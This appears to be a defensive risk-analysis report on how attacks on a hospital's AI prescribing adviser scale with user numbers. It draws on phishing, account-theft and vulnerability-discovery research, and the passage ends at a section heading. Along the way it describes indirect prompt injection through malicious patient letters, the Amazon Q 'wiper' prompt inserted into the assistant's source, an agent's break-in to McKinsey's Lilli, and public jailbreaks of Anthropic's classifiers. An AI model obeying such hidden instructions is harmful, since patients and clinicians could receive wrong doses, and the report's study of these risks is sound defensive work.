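The testers measured the 2% success rate after the engineers' repair. Before the repair it was 28%, which would have meant 0.25 successful attacks in the pilot. The repair made each letter 14 times less likely to work, but general release would bring 250 times as many letters as the pilot. The repaired adviser in general release would therefore have about 18 times as many successful attacks as the unrepaired one in the pilot.

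The model gives 250-fold growth only if attempts per user and the chance that each attempt succeeds stay the same as users are added. Attempts per user stay constant if attackers send something to everyone, fall if a fixed number of attackers have more people to choose from, and rise if a larger system attracts more attackers. Adding users doesn't by itself change the chance of success, but later users may be less careful than the pilot's volunteers, and engineers may have changed the software by the time they join.

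### Stolen accounts

If each account has a probability p of being stolen in a year, and thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least one of n accounts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.1%, the results are:

| Accounts | Chance of at least one theft in a year | Expected thefts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 18% | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 5 |
| 50,000 | Practically 100% | 50 |

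Once the chance of at least one theft is close to 100%, it barely rises as the hospital adds accounts, but the expected number of thefts keeps growing in proportion to the number of accounts. Even if a second login step made theft 100 times less likely, 50,000 accounts would still have a 39% chance of at least one theft in a year, about twice the chance for 200 accounts without that step.

Data from Google accounts suggest that a rate of 0.1% is plausible. *Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion* (Bursztein, Benko and colleagues, 2014) covers break-ins by people, rather than automated software, who then looked for ways to profit from the account. In 2012 and 2013 there were an average of nine such break-ins per million active users per day, or about 0.33% a year. At that rate, 200 accounts would have a 48% chance of at least one break-in in a year, and 50,000 accounts would have about 164. These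 accounts belonged to members of the public more than a decade ago, so the figure is only a rough guide to hospital logins today.

UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* describes an experiment in which researchers sent ten different fake phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees of the university's health system over eight months. In the first month, 10% of employees clicked on a link, and by the eighth month more than half had done so at least once. An email about updating an Outlook password fooled 1.82% of recipients, while one about the holiday policy fooled 30.8%.

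After a click, the employee still has to type in a password and the thief has to get past any second login step before the theft succeeds. But even the less effective email would have a 97% chance of getting at least one click from 200 people, if they acted independently. A pilot is therefore already large enough for an attacker who needs only one click. Adding users raises the number of clicks from four to about 910, but hardly changes the chance of getting at least one.

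Thefts aren't independent, because thieves use one account to reach others. Bursztein and colleagues found that victims' contacts lost their accounts at 36 times the rate of a random sample of users. Suppose thieves always steal all ten of a ward's adviser accounts together, and each ward has a 0.1% chance of an attack in a year. The expected number of stolen accounts is the same as before, but the chance of any theft among 200 accounts falls from 18% to 2%. For 50,000 accounts it is still 99.3%. Clustering therefore makes a small group more likely to avoid theft entirely, but increases the number of accounts it loses if an attack happens.

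### Rare failures

Some failures occur without an attacker. Suppose the adviser gives a dangerously wrong dose once in a million ordinary queries. The pilot's 360,000 queries over 90 days would produce an average of 0.36 failures, or a 30% chance of at least one. General release would produce an average of 90 failures in the same period.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, describe the same problem for language models in general: a model can behave safely in a small trial and still fail when far more people use it, even if they ask the same kinds of question. They give each query an elicitation probability, which is the chance that this exact query produces a specified bad output when someone submits it once. The chance of at least one bad output from n queries is then

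1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

where p₁ is the elicitation probability of the first query, and so on. This is the stolen-account formula with a different probability for each query.

The differences between queries matter because they determine whether an attacker can exploit a failure. If every query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a wrong dose, someone who sees a failure can't easily reproduce it. Suppose instead that all the failures come from an odd way of writing kidney results, which appears in one query in 500,000 and produces a wrong dose half the time. The average is still one failure per million queries, but anyone who discovers the format can reuse it and get a wrong dose about half the time.

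The expected number of these queries is 0.72 in the pilot and 180 in general release. More users therefore find more failures that an attacker could repeat. Users who find a failure may report it to the hospital or tell someone who wants to misuse it.

### Hostile users

Some people with legitimate accounts will attack the system themselves. If one clinician in 10,000 would do this, the pilot has a 2% chance of including at least one attacker. At general release, the chance is 99.3% and the expected number is five.

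The average number of attempts per user does not show how much users differ. If five of 50,000 clinicians each used an AI agent to send 10,000 malicious queries, the average would be one attempt per user, although the other 49,995 had made none. Limiting each user to 200 queries a day would hold those five to a combined 1,000 a day without affecting a clinician who normally sends 20.

The number of hostile users may grow faster than the total number of users. The hospital group knows its 200 volunteers, and a clinician with a grudge may not volunteer to test new software. If the group later opened the adviser to patients, it would admit people who had no hospital job or professional licence to lose if they misused it.

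### Attractiveness to outsiders

A larger system can also attract attackers who would have ignored a smaller one. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a simple formula for attackers who want money:

value of an attack = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and building the attack

Suppose the vitamin seller makes $10 from each clinician whose recommendations he changes, and the attack costs $5,000. Attacking the pilot would lose him $3,000, while attacking the general release would earn him $495,000. He breaks even at 500 clinicians. A rational seller makes no attempts below that number, so attempts start suddenly when the system becomes worth attacking, rather than growing smoothly with the number of users.

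Larger systems usually have better defences, but these may not deter the attacker. Even if the attack cost ten times as much after general release, he would make $450,000. Carlini and colleagues likewise argue that attacking ordinary software with 10 million users probably costs much more than attacking software with 10,000, but not 1,000 times more. Malaiya's *Vulnerability Discovery Models* lists a larger installed base, the number of people or machines using a product, among the things that attract people who look for flaws.

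AI is weakening the protection that small systems get from being unprofitable to attack. If an AI agent reduced the seller's costs to $100, he would break even at ten clinicians and could make $1,900 from the pilot. Carlini and colleagues predicted in May 2025 that language models would make it worthwhile to attack many programs with few users. They noted that the model's mistakes would hardly matter, because an attacker who loses 10% of his attempts to them loses only about 10% of his income. CodeWall's attack on Lilli cost $20 in model usage, which suggests that the prediction was sound.

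### New connections and permissions

The adviser will probably change as it spreads. The pilot might run in one hospital with one patient-record system, while general release might cover 100 hospitals, each with its own software for importing letters. If each import program has a 2% chance of a serious configuration mistake, the chance of at least one mistake rises from 2% to 87%. The group made the new connections to serve new users, so the users caused this rise only indirectly. Unlike the earlier routes, this one enlarges the attack surface as well as the exposure.

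Whether adding sites weakens the whole system depends on how their defences combine. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses city walls to illustrate three cases. In the first, safety depends on everyone's combined effort, as when builders all strengthen the same wall. In the second, it depends on the weakest link, such as the lowest point of the wall. In the third, it depends on the strongest defence, as when there are several walls and only the highest matters.

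Varian finds that when some people find security work more burdensome than others, adding people makes a weakest-link system less reliable and a combined-effort system more reliable. A larger group is more likely to include someone who finds the work burdensome and neglects it, which harms the weakest-link system, and someone who finds it easy and does it, which helps the combined-effort system. If everyone is identical, adding people to a weakest-link system doesn't change its reliability.

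If a hundred hospitals each configure their own import software, and a break-in at any one of them gives access to the shared guideline library, the library is only as secure as the least secure hospital. The group could avoid much of this risk by supplying one well-tested import program to all of them, although a flaw in that program would then affect every hospital.

New permissions increase the harm each attack can do, even if the number of malicious letters stays the same. If the adviser starts preparing repeat prescriptions overnight, for example, an instruction hidden in a letter can affect patients whose clinicians haven't asked the adviser anything.

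### When one attack reaches everyone

The harm from a false entry in the shared guideline library grows with the number of clinicians who use the adviser, but the harm from a malicious letter does not.

In July 2025, a single malicious change nearly harmed many users of Amazon Q Developer, an AI assistant for programmers. AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud business, reported that an attacker had added code to the assistant's public source code, and that an automatic process had included it in an official release. A syntax error stopped the code from running. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) describes the addition as an instruction of the kind used to wipe data, and reports that people had installed the extension more than 964,000 times. That total covers all versions, so fewer people would have received the bad one, but the attacker needed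 to change the source only once, however many users the assistant had.

McKinsey's Lilli had the same weakness in its writable system prompts. According to CodeWall's figures, reported by the security site NHIMG, more than 70% of the firm's 43,000 or more employees use Lilli and send it over 500,000 prompts a month. If one changed instruction applied to every answer, it could have affected as many as 117,000 answers in a week.

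Losses can therefore grow faster than the number of users. If attacks on the adviser's guideline library became 250 times as frequent, and each reached 250 times as many clinicians, the total loss would be 62,500 times as large. This is close to a worst case. If the number of attacks stayed the same, the loss would grow only 250-fold.

More users can also shorten an attack, because more people can notice it. Suppose a false guideline affects 1% of queries, each wrong recommendation has a one-in-1,000 chance of making a clinician report it, and engineers take two days after the first report to remove the guideline. The first report will come after an average of 1,000 wrong recommendations, whatever the number of users.

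| | Pilot | General release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong recommendations per day | 40 | 10,000 |
| Average time to first report | 25 days | 2.4 hours |
| Wrong recommendations before the report | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong recommendations during the two-day repair | 80 | 20,000 |
| Total | 1,080 | 21,000 |

The total harm grows about 19-fold, much less than the number of users. In general release, nearly all the harm happens after the first report, so a switch that lets staff disable a guideline within minutes would prevent most of it, though it would make little difference in the pilot. If the false advice is too subtle for anyone to report, more observers don't help, and the harm grows 250-fold.

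### Twenty staff officers or a million shoppers

Suppose two organisations use the same software, which compares options and recommends one. Twenty military staff officers ask it which road a convoy should take. A million shoppers ask it which kettle to buy. Each officer sends 20 queries a day and each shopper sends one. With the same illustrative rates as before, the expected numbers over 90 days are:

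| | 20 officers | 1 million shoppers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queries | 36,000 | 90 million |
| Rare failures | 0.036 | 90 |
| Stolen accounts | 0.005 | About 250 |
| Hostile users | 0.002 | 100 |

The table gives a chance of about 0.5% that a thief gets an officer's account, but the true chance could be far higher, because the rate of 0.1% a year was an assumption about ordinary users. A foreign intelligence service might spend millions of dollars to find out where the convoy is going or send it down a mined road, far more than anyone would spend to influence the purchase of a kettle.

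The main objection to linking exposure with headcount is that determined attackers choose targets for their value. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* explains that attacks requiring effort for each victim reach far fewer people than automated ones, so they are profitable only if the victims are worth more than average. The attacker needs value that is visible and concentrated in a few people, and ignores everyone else. Wealth is one example, since fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, and the 20 officers are another.

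Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, adds that there can't be a determined attacker for every user. If the internet had two billion users and two million attackers, there would be 1,000 users for each attacker. Adding users doesn't create more attackers, and it can make valuable targets harder to find. If one user in 10,000 is worth attacking, and an attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed, he has to find signs that are about 500 times as common among worthwhile targets as among other users.

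*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) uses a similar argument to explain why most internet users seem to escape harm each year despite poor security. An attacker who knows the name of someone's dog might occasionally get into their bank account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than it earned. An attack on a large group has to be profitable on average, so one careless person doesn't make it worthwhile.

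That reasoning depends on how much a thief can do with one account. If a clinician's account gives access only to her own patients' records, he needs many accounts to make much money, so it matters how careful clinicians are on average. If any account can edit the shared guideline library, he needs only one, and he can get it from the most careless of 50,000 clinicians. A hospital can therefore weaken the link between the number of users and harm by limiting what each account can do.

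The objection defeats the claim that a system with more users always attracts more attacks than a system with fewer. It does much less damage to the separate routes by which users add exposure:

- **Rare failures** survive completely, because they don't depend on an attacker's choices.
- **Stolen accounts** survive for automated attacks such as mass phishing. Herley calls these scalable, meaning that doubling the number of targets adds very little to the cost. For a spy pursuing one officer, the number of other accounts matters only if they offer an easier way in.
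- **Hostile users** survive because they arrive with the other users. Their number depends on who those people are, so 20 vetted officers should include fewer than 20 random shoppers.
- **New connections** survive, and they help the determined attacker as well as the opportunist.
- **Attractiveness** survives only where more users mean more value. This is true of the adviser, whose new clinicians prescribe for patients much as the first 200 did, but it isn't true of a comparison between officers and shoppers.

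AI may also let attackers target many people individually. Carlini and colleagues argue that attackers used to choose between reaching many people and studying a few closely, because studying people took human labour. A language model can do some of that work for every victim. In one experiment, searching about half a million emails from the energy company Enron with language models cost $60 to $100, and one model found more than 600 passwords, about twice as many as a conventional tool. If personal attacks become that cheap, ordinary clinicians could start to receive the tailored messages that attackers once saved for generals and bank directors. The change would be less noticeable to military officers, whom attackers already had reason to study individually.

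### Where the claim holds

People who say "more users, more exposure" usually mean that more users lead to more successful attacks and more harm. That conclusion depends on several premises, any of which may be false.

Exposure grows with the number of users only if the added users use the system. The figures for the adviser assume that all 50,000 clinicians send 20 queries a day, but early volunteers are often the keenest users. If each clinician in the general release sent one query a week, the total would be about 7,100 a day, less than twice the pilot's 4,000. User-days and queries are therefore better measures of exposure than the number of accounts.

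Exposure grows with the number of users only if more use leads to more attempts. A vitamin seller who can write only 100 malicious letters a month will send 100 whether the adviser has 1,000 users or 50,000, even though the number of genuine letters grows. A seller whose AI agent writes the letters doesn't have this limit and can send more as the number of users grows.

In the indirect injection contest described by Dziemian and colleagues, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts. After deployment, the success rate can change. A hospital's engineers may repair a flaw after the first reported success, and later attempts at the same trick will then fail. Attackers can also learn, and a seller who discovers which wording works will succeed more often afterwards.

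Finally, for exposure to grow with the number of users, more successful attacks must cause more harm. They usually do if the attacks are similar, but the result of an attack can range from someone taking an unnecessary vitamin tablet to a fatal overdose. A thousand attacks on shoppers could easily do less harm than one attack on a convoy.

| Growth in successful attacks | Conditions | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
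| Proportional to users | Attempts per user and the chance of success stay the same | A criminal sends the same phishing email to every clinician |
| Faster | Attackers ignored the smaller system, later users are less trustworthy, or new sites add weak connections | The vitamin seller starts once he can reach more than 500 clinicians |
| Slower | Later users are less active, attackers run short of time, or more reports lead to quicker repairs | Clinicians report a suspicious letter, and engineers block all similar ones |
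| Absent | The attacker wants one particular target, or makes a fixed number of attempts with a fixed chance of success | A spy pursues one officer's account |

The hospital group should therefore estimate each route separately instead of multiplying everything by 250. Rare failures will probably grow roughly in proportion to queries, and thefts through mass phishing in proportion to accounts. Attacks for profit could grow much faster, because there may have been none during the pilot. Attempts to steal one particular patient's records may grow little, because a spy who wants them may have been trying since the first day.

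## Evidence on user numbers, discovered flaws and attacks

The figures for the prescribing adviser are based on assumed rates. Most of the real data on users and flaws come from conventional software such as Windows, because public databases have recorded its vulnerabilities for decades. Each entry records a flaw that someone found and reported, but not how many flaws remain or how many people attacked the software. Much of the disagreement among researchers comes from this missing information.

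### Models that link discovery to use

Alhazmi and Malaiya, in *Modeling the Vulnerability Discovery Process*, start from the way attention to an operating system changes over its life. Few people look for flaws in a new system that hardly anyone uses. More people look as its installed base grows, and they lose interest when a newer version replaces it. The model expresses this as

dΩ/dt = AΩ(B − Ω)

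Here Ω is the number of vulnerabilities found so far, B is the number that people will eventually find, and A is a constant that sets the pace. The term (B − Ω) is the number left to find, so discovery slows as flaws run out. The other Ω makes discovery speed up at the start, and it stands in for the growing installed base. The solution is an S-shaped curve,

Ω(t) = B / (BCe^(−ABt) + 1)

where C depends on the starting point. Discovery is fastest when people have found half the flaws, at a rate of AB²/4.

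For Windows 98, Malaiya gives A = 0.004873, B = 37.7 and C = 0.554, with time in months. These values imply about 0.3 new flaws a month in January 1999, when the data begin, rising to a peak of 1.7 a month in mid-2000 and then declining.

The equation doesn't contain the number of users. The slow start would look the same if the number of users never changed and researchers simply took a while to learn how the software worked. A second version of the model deals with this by replacing calendar time with accumulated use:

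E = Σᵢ (internet users in month i × share of them using the system)

flaws found = B(1 − e^(−λE))

E is measured in millions of user-months, and λ is roughly the chance that a million user-months will expose any particular remaining flaw. The fitted values are B = 37 and λ = 0.000505 for Windows 98, and B = 108 and λ = 0.003061 for Windows NT 4.0. These values imply that, at the start, people found one flaw per 54 million user-months of Windows 98 and one per 3 million user-months of NT.

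That is an 18-fold difference between two products from the same company, so the rate of discovery per user on one product is a poor guide to the rate on another. NT's flaws may have been more rewarding to find because many servers ran it.

Alhazmi and Malaiya compared the time-based curve with four other models, all of which assume that people search equally hard for flaws throughout a product's life. The table gives each model's score on the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Lower is better, and scores are comparable only within a column.

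| Model | Windows 95 | Red Hat Linux 6.2 | Windows XP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic (S-shaped) | 639 | 430 | 273 |
| Discovery rate changes steadily | 845 | 470 | 249 |
| Discovery rate declines exponentially | 855 | 470 | 285 |
| Total grows logarithmically | 848 | 470 | 284 |
| Thermodynamic (rate falls as 1/time) | 947 | 573 | 373 |

On Windows 95, which had nearly reached the end of its life, the logistic curve was the only one of the five models to pass a standard test of fit. On the other two systems, only the thermodynamic model failed. The model with a steadily changing rate fit best on Windows XP, where the discovery of flaws had not yet slowed down.

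These fits are weaker evidence than they look, because each point on a cumulative curve includes all the flaws counted before it. The points are therefore bound to lie near some smooth line, yet the test treats them as independent. A curve that fits past counts well can also forecast badly. When 88 flaws were known in Windows XP, the fitted curve gave an eventual total of about 108, but Malaiya's later lecture slides list 728. For Windows 98, the curve gave 38 and the slides list 84. The counts may come from different databases, and some of the extra flaws may have been found in newer versions of Windows that shared the same code. Even so, a hospital that had planned its repairs around the smaller numbers would have had far too few engineers.

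Most of the early evidence for vulnerability discovery models came from the people who proposed them, according to *An empirical methodology to evaluate vulnerability discovery models* (2014). *A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models* (2013) reports that the logistic model had been tested on several kinds of software, including browsers and web servers, while its rivals had usually been tested on one data set each. Nguyen and Massacci tested the models on Firefox, Chrome and Internet Explorer in *An Idea of an Independent Validation of Vulnerability Discovery Models* (2012). Some didn't fit at all, and the evidence for others was mixed.

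### The quiet period after a release

In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010), Clark, Frei and colleagues found that the discovery of security flaws doesn't follow the pattern expected for ordinary bugs, where people find the easy ones soon after release and then slow down. They collected 700 releases of 38 popular programs, including operating systems, browsers and servers, and more than 30,000 exploitable vulnerabilities disclosed between 1999 and early 2008. For each release, they compared the time from release to the first vulnerability with the time from the first to the second.

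The first wait was longer than the second in 431 releases, or 62%. Its median length was 110 days, and it ranged from one day to more than three years. The median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54 overall and 1.8 for major releases.

The 62% should be compared with 50%, because if people found flaws at random and at a constant rate, the first wait would be the longer one half the time. In 2004 the share was 49%, so that year showed no sign of a quiet period. The result also depends on which flaws are counted. About a fifth of the first vulnerabilities were already public when the new version came out. Including them cuts the median wait to 83 days and the median ratio to 1.0, so that measure shows no quiet period. The effect seems to be real for newly discovered flaws, but it is modest, and an owner can lose it by releasing a version with a flaw that is already public.

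Clark and colleagues think that attackers need time to get to know a program. Their best evidence is that 77% of the first vulnerabilities found in a version also affected earlier versions, so these flaws had been overlooked before and were not especially easy to find. The ratio was almost twice as high when the first flaw was in code new to that version, as one would expect if unfamiliar code takes longer to attack.

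All 38 programs were popular and the study didn't count their users, so it can't separate the effect of growing familiarity with the software from that of a growing installed base. Either would produce the slow start in the logistic curve. For the adviser, a slow start caused by having few users would last as long as the pilot, but one caused by unfamiliarity would end once someone had studied the software for long enough, even if only 200 clinicians were using it.

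### What bug bounties add

Bug bounty data come closer to measuring how many people are searching for flaws. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, analysed the rewards paid by 35 public programmes on the website HackerOne. The number of flaws found in a programme grew roughly as the number of bug hunters to the power 1.10. Doubling the number of hunters was therefore associated with about 2.1 times as many flaws found, and a tenfold increase with about 12.6 times as many.

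No single bug hunter could have replaced the group, because hunters rarely made many discoveries within one programme. A tenth find by the same person was about 1.4% as common as a first. Maillart and colleagues attribute this to differences in skill and outlook, with each person finding flaws that others miss and then running out of ideas. The ten professionals who tested a university network showed the same pattern on a smaller scale.

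However, hunters were not randomly assigned to the programmes being compared. A company with a large, flawed website may attract more hunters because there are more flaws to find. The data also come from paid rewards, so people who searched and found nothing are probably missing. Both problems could make extra hunters look more productive than they are.

Discovery was fastest in the first weeks and then declined roughly as 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since the programme's launch. At that rate, a programme gets about 40% as many reports in its tenth week as in its first, and 16% as many in its hundredth. A bounty's launch attracts many searchers at once, often to software that has been in use for years, so this early peak does not necessarily contradict Clark's quiet period. There were exceptions, such as Twitter, which received reports at an almost constant rate, and the Russian social network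 VKontakte, where reports peaked months after launch.

Hunters also leave for newer programmes, where easy finds are more likely, so the decline doesn't prove that the flaws were running out. In the simplest version of the team's analysis, each new programme launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing one. If reports about a hospital's adviser dwindled, the product could be safer or the hunters could have gone elsewhere.

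### More searching or more flaws

That ambiguity affects every count of discovered flaws. The number found in a month is

flaws found = amount of searching × flaws found per unit of searching

and the databases record only the left-hand side. Ten people who each find half a flaw a month produce five. So do 20 people who each find a quarter of one, although the software in the second case has become twice as hard to break.

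Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, looked for trends in the rate at which vulnerabilities were discovered in four operating systems (Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0). Each had between 39 and 111 known vulnerabilities. Rescorla fitted both a straight line and an exponential decline to the data and found no significant trend in any of the systems. When he grouped vulnerabilities by the year in which they entered the software, the discovery rate clearly declined only for those from 1999. The data were compatible with a constant rate of discovery over many years.

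This result counts against the logistic model, which predicts that the discovery rate rises and then falls. It is weaker evidence against a link between discovery and user numbers. Rescorla could measure effort only by the number of flaws found, and suggests that an apparent early rise might have come from wider deployment. The tests could also have missed a real trend because there were so few flaws per system.

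*Software Security Growth Modeling* (Ozment, 2005) tried to improve the data by tracing each vulnerability in the operating system OpenBSD 2.2 to the day it entered the code. The data covered 68 independent vulnerabilities over 54 months. Three of seven models fitted acceptably, and the best of them estimated that people had found 58% of the flaws. But a separate test couldn't rule out that the rate of discovery had no trend. Ozment attributes an initial rise in the rate to the sudden increase in users after release, but warns that the number of users may not track the number of people looking for flaws. Interest in computer security grew sharply during the study, so the rate could have held steady because more people were searching for fewer flaws.

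*Milk or Wine*, a longer study by Ozment and Schechter, did find a decline in reported flaws. It followed OpenBSD for seven and a half years from version 2.3. Of the flaws present at the start, people reported 58 in the first half of that period and 28 in the second. The drop was statistically significant but slow, since half of these flaws went unreported for at least 2.6 years. This study, too, did not adjust for the effort people put into finding flaws. OpenBSD's developers are also unusually concerned with security, so other software may improve more slowly.

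Record-keeping also distorts the counts. Malaiya's slides show 93 of Internet Explorer's 444 vulnerabilities appearing in December, whereas an even spread over the year would put 37 in each month. Rescorla suspected that a similar peak at the end of 1999 came from someone tidying up the database.

Together, these studies support the fairly weak claim that more people searching usually find more flaws, at least for a time, and that more users often bring more searchers. None of the studies isolates the effect of adding users.

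### Reports, repairs and spending

More discoveries aren't necessarily bad for users, because people who find flaws often report them. Under the effort-based model, a popular product becomes safer faster if engineers repair each flaw as soon as someone finds it. The table applies the values for Windows NT to two imaginary products that start with the same 108 flaws and never receive new code.

| | 1 million users | 10 million users |
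| --- | --- | --- |
| New flaws found per month at release | 0.33 | 3.3 |
| After five years | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| After ten years | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Flaws left after ten years | 75 | 3 |

The larger product has ten times as many discoveries as the smaller one at first, but about a third as many after ten years. A comparison at a single point in time could therefore show discoveries rising or falling with the number of users, depending on the products' ages.

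Software rarely goes ten years without changing. Even in OpenBSD, whose developers are cautious, up to 39% of the code in the last version studied was new or altered since the first. Malaiya notes that if developers add flaws as fast as others remove them, and the product keeps its market share, people can keep finding flaws at a steady rate for years. The hospital group will keep adding guidelines and connections to its adviser, so it can't assume the flaws will run out.

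Having more users can also provide more money for defence. If the group spent $10 per clinician on security each year, it would have $2,000 for the pilot and $500,000 after general release. The same repair also costs far less per clinician when it protects 50,000 of them instead of 200. Alhazmi and Malaiya expect developers to put more effort into testing products that many people use. But the owner may not spend the extra money on security.

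A report helps only if the repair reaches users before attackers do. Rescorla's article was mainly about this problem. Announcing a flaw gives attackers a description of it while many machines remain unrepaired, sometimes for months. In the simplest version of the argument, announcing a flaw reduces the expected harm only if

p × (harm from secret attacks + harm from public attacks) > harm from public attacks

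where p is the chance that attackers would have found the flaw anyway. Suppose secret attacks would cost $50,000 and the attacks that follow an announcement would cost $100,000. The announcement is then worthwhile only if p is more than two-thirds.

This calculation assumes that repairing a flaw means announcing it. If the hospital group runs one central copy of the adviser, engineers can repair it for everyone before publishing anything. That removes most of the harm from public attacks, so extra reports from extra users are much more clearly a benefit. Rescorla's objection still applies if 100 hospitals each run their own copy and install updates on their own schedule.

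### From operating systems to AI

The findings apply most directly to the parts of an AI system that are conventional software. The adviser's database, login page and import programs can contain the same kinds of flaw as Windows or a web server, and a flaw of this kind opened McKinsey's Lilli to attack.

Discovery models fit the AI model itself less well, because they assume a fixed number of separate flaws, each of which disappears after a repair. An AI model's tendency to follow hidden instructions is a single weakness that an indefinite number of wordings can exploit, and repairs rarely remove it. In the indirect injection contest, successes kept rising in proportion to attempts. A count of remaining flaws would mean little for an AI model, and the slowdown seen in bug bounties might come late or not at all.

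For AI systems, the number of users may also be a better proxy for the number of people looking for flaws than it was in Ozment's data, at least for attacks that need only a text box. Alhazmi and Malaiya observe that finding a vulnerability in an operating system takes significant technical expertise, so nearly all users of Windows 98 contributed nothing to the search. But anyone who can type can try to manipulate a chatbot, and some people will do it out of curiosity.

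Anthropic's 2025 tests of its Constitutional Classifiers seem at first to show a larger group succeeding where a smaller one failed. The classifiers filter a chatbot's inputs and outputs, here to block help with chemical weapons and similar dangers. In a private bounty lasting about two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000, and nobody found one.

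The company then opened a version to the public for a week in February. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 conversations over an estimated 3,700 hours. Four of them got past all eight levels of the challenge, and one did so with a universal jailbreak.

But the two groups attacked different systems. The version in the private bounty refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power to be practical, so Anthropic changed the classifiers before the public trial. The questions and the rules for success also differed. A filter that lets more harmless requests through may also let more attacks through, which could explain the result even if crowd size had no effect.

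The public trial had 85% more participants but only about 23% more estimated searching time, so more effort alone is not a very satisfying explanation for the rise from no successes to four. The wider public might have included people with unusual skills, as one would expect from the bounty research. To test this, Anthropic would have had to give the same system to randomly chosen groups of different sizes, with the same questions and prizes. The trials are good evidence that finding no successes among 183 people didn't settle how a revised system would perform in public, but they don't measure what the additional people contributed.

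### When AI does the searching

AI is now weakening the link between user numbers and searching for flaws by increasing searching without an increase in users. Clubic (November 2026) reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that people had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The number of people using software didn't double in a year, and programs are unlikely to have become twice as flawed. The surge is therefore a clear example of more searching being mistaken for more flaws, the error Ozment warned about.

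VulnCheck also found that the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%. Attackers still ignore the typical new entry, but a steady share of a larger total means more exploited vulnerabilities. 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400, while the same share of the previous year's total would be fewer than 700. The figures can't show whether AI caused that increase. They may also be too low, because attackers may start using some of the recent flaws later, and a vulnerability counts as exploited only when someone notices an attack.

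Repairs have not kept up with the discovery of flaws. VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found with AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026). Some of the 4,866 may have been fixed but not yet marked. Still, many reports are useful only if engineers have time to act on them, and a volunteer who maintains a small program can't repair flaws as fast as an AI agent finds them.

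AI agents may make the most difference for software with few users. The logistic curve starts slowly because an unpopular system attracts few people looking for flaws, and Clark's quiet period probably exists because people take time to learn unfamiliar code. An AI agent can read a program's documentation in minutes and keep testing a product that few people would bother to examine. CodeWall's agent needed two hours to find a way into Lilli, which only McKinsey's staff use. The median quiet period of 110 days, measured on software from 1999 to 2007, is therefore no basis for assuming that a hospital's pilot will run for three months before anyone finds a flaw.

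Defenders can use the same tools. Before the first clinician signs in, the hospital group could have agents search the adviser's import programs and login system and find flaws that might once have stayed hidden through millions of user-months. This works best for flaws that are visible in code or that a deliberate attack can expose. An agent is less likely to anticipate the unusual way one hospital writes its kidney results, which may show up only when a clinician there asks about a patient.

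## Why a small pilot cannot measure exposure

The hospital group cannot measure the adviser's exposure by counting incidents in the pilot, because the most likely count is zero. An incident here is a malicious letter that works, a stolen account or a clinician who attacks the system. At the illustrative rates used earlier, a 90-day pilot with 200 clinicians has a better than 90% chance of ending without one. The same rates would produce about 22 incidents in the first 90 days of general release.

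### The rule of three

A count of zero can still rule out high rates. Suppose each user-day has a probability r of an incident, and user-days are independent. The chance that n user-days pass without an incident is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of r at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When r is small, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so

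r ≈ 3/n

This bound comes from the rule of three. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that if the true rate were above this bound, a clean record of this length would occur at most 5% of the time. This doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound.

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What rate can a clean pilot not rule out? | 3 ÷ 18,000 | 1 in 6,000 user-days |
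| How many user-days are there in a year of general release? | 50,000 × 365 | 18.25 million |
| How many incidents a year does that rate allow? | 18.25 million ÷ 6,000 | About 3,000 |
| What if staff notice only a quarter of incidents? | 3,000 × 4 | About 12,000 |
| How many clean user-days would bring the bound down to ten incidents a year? | 3 × 18.25 million ÷ 10 | About 5.5 million |
| How long would 200 clinicians take to supply them? | 5.5 million ÷ 73,000 a year | About 75 years |

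All 50,000 clinicians together could supply 5.5 million user-days in 110 days, but by then the exposure the group wanted to measure in advance would already have happened.

The true number could be ten or zero, so the figure of 3,000 is not a forecast. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, notes that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is.

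Small pilots work much better for common harms. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the example of cisplatin, a cancer drug that can permanently damage the hearing of up to 31% of patients at a certain dose. If seven patients take it with a protective treatment and none loses any hearing, doctors can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate of hearing loss with the treatment is below 31%. But the rate could still be 28%, and Carter and Woolson warn against inferring that a treatment is harmless because no harm appeared in a small trial.

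### Differences between a pilot and general use

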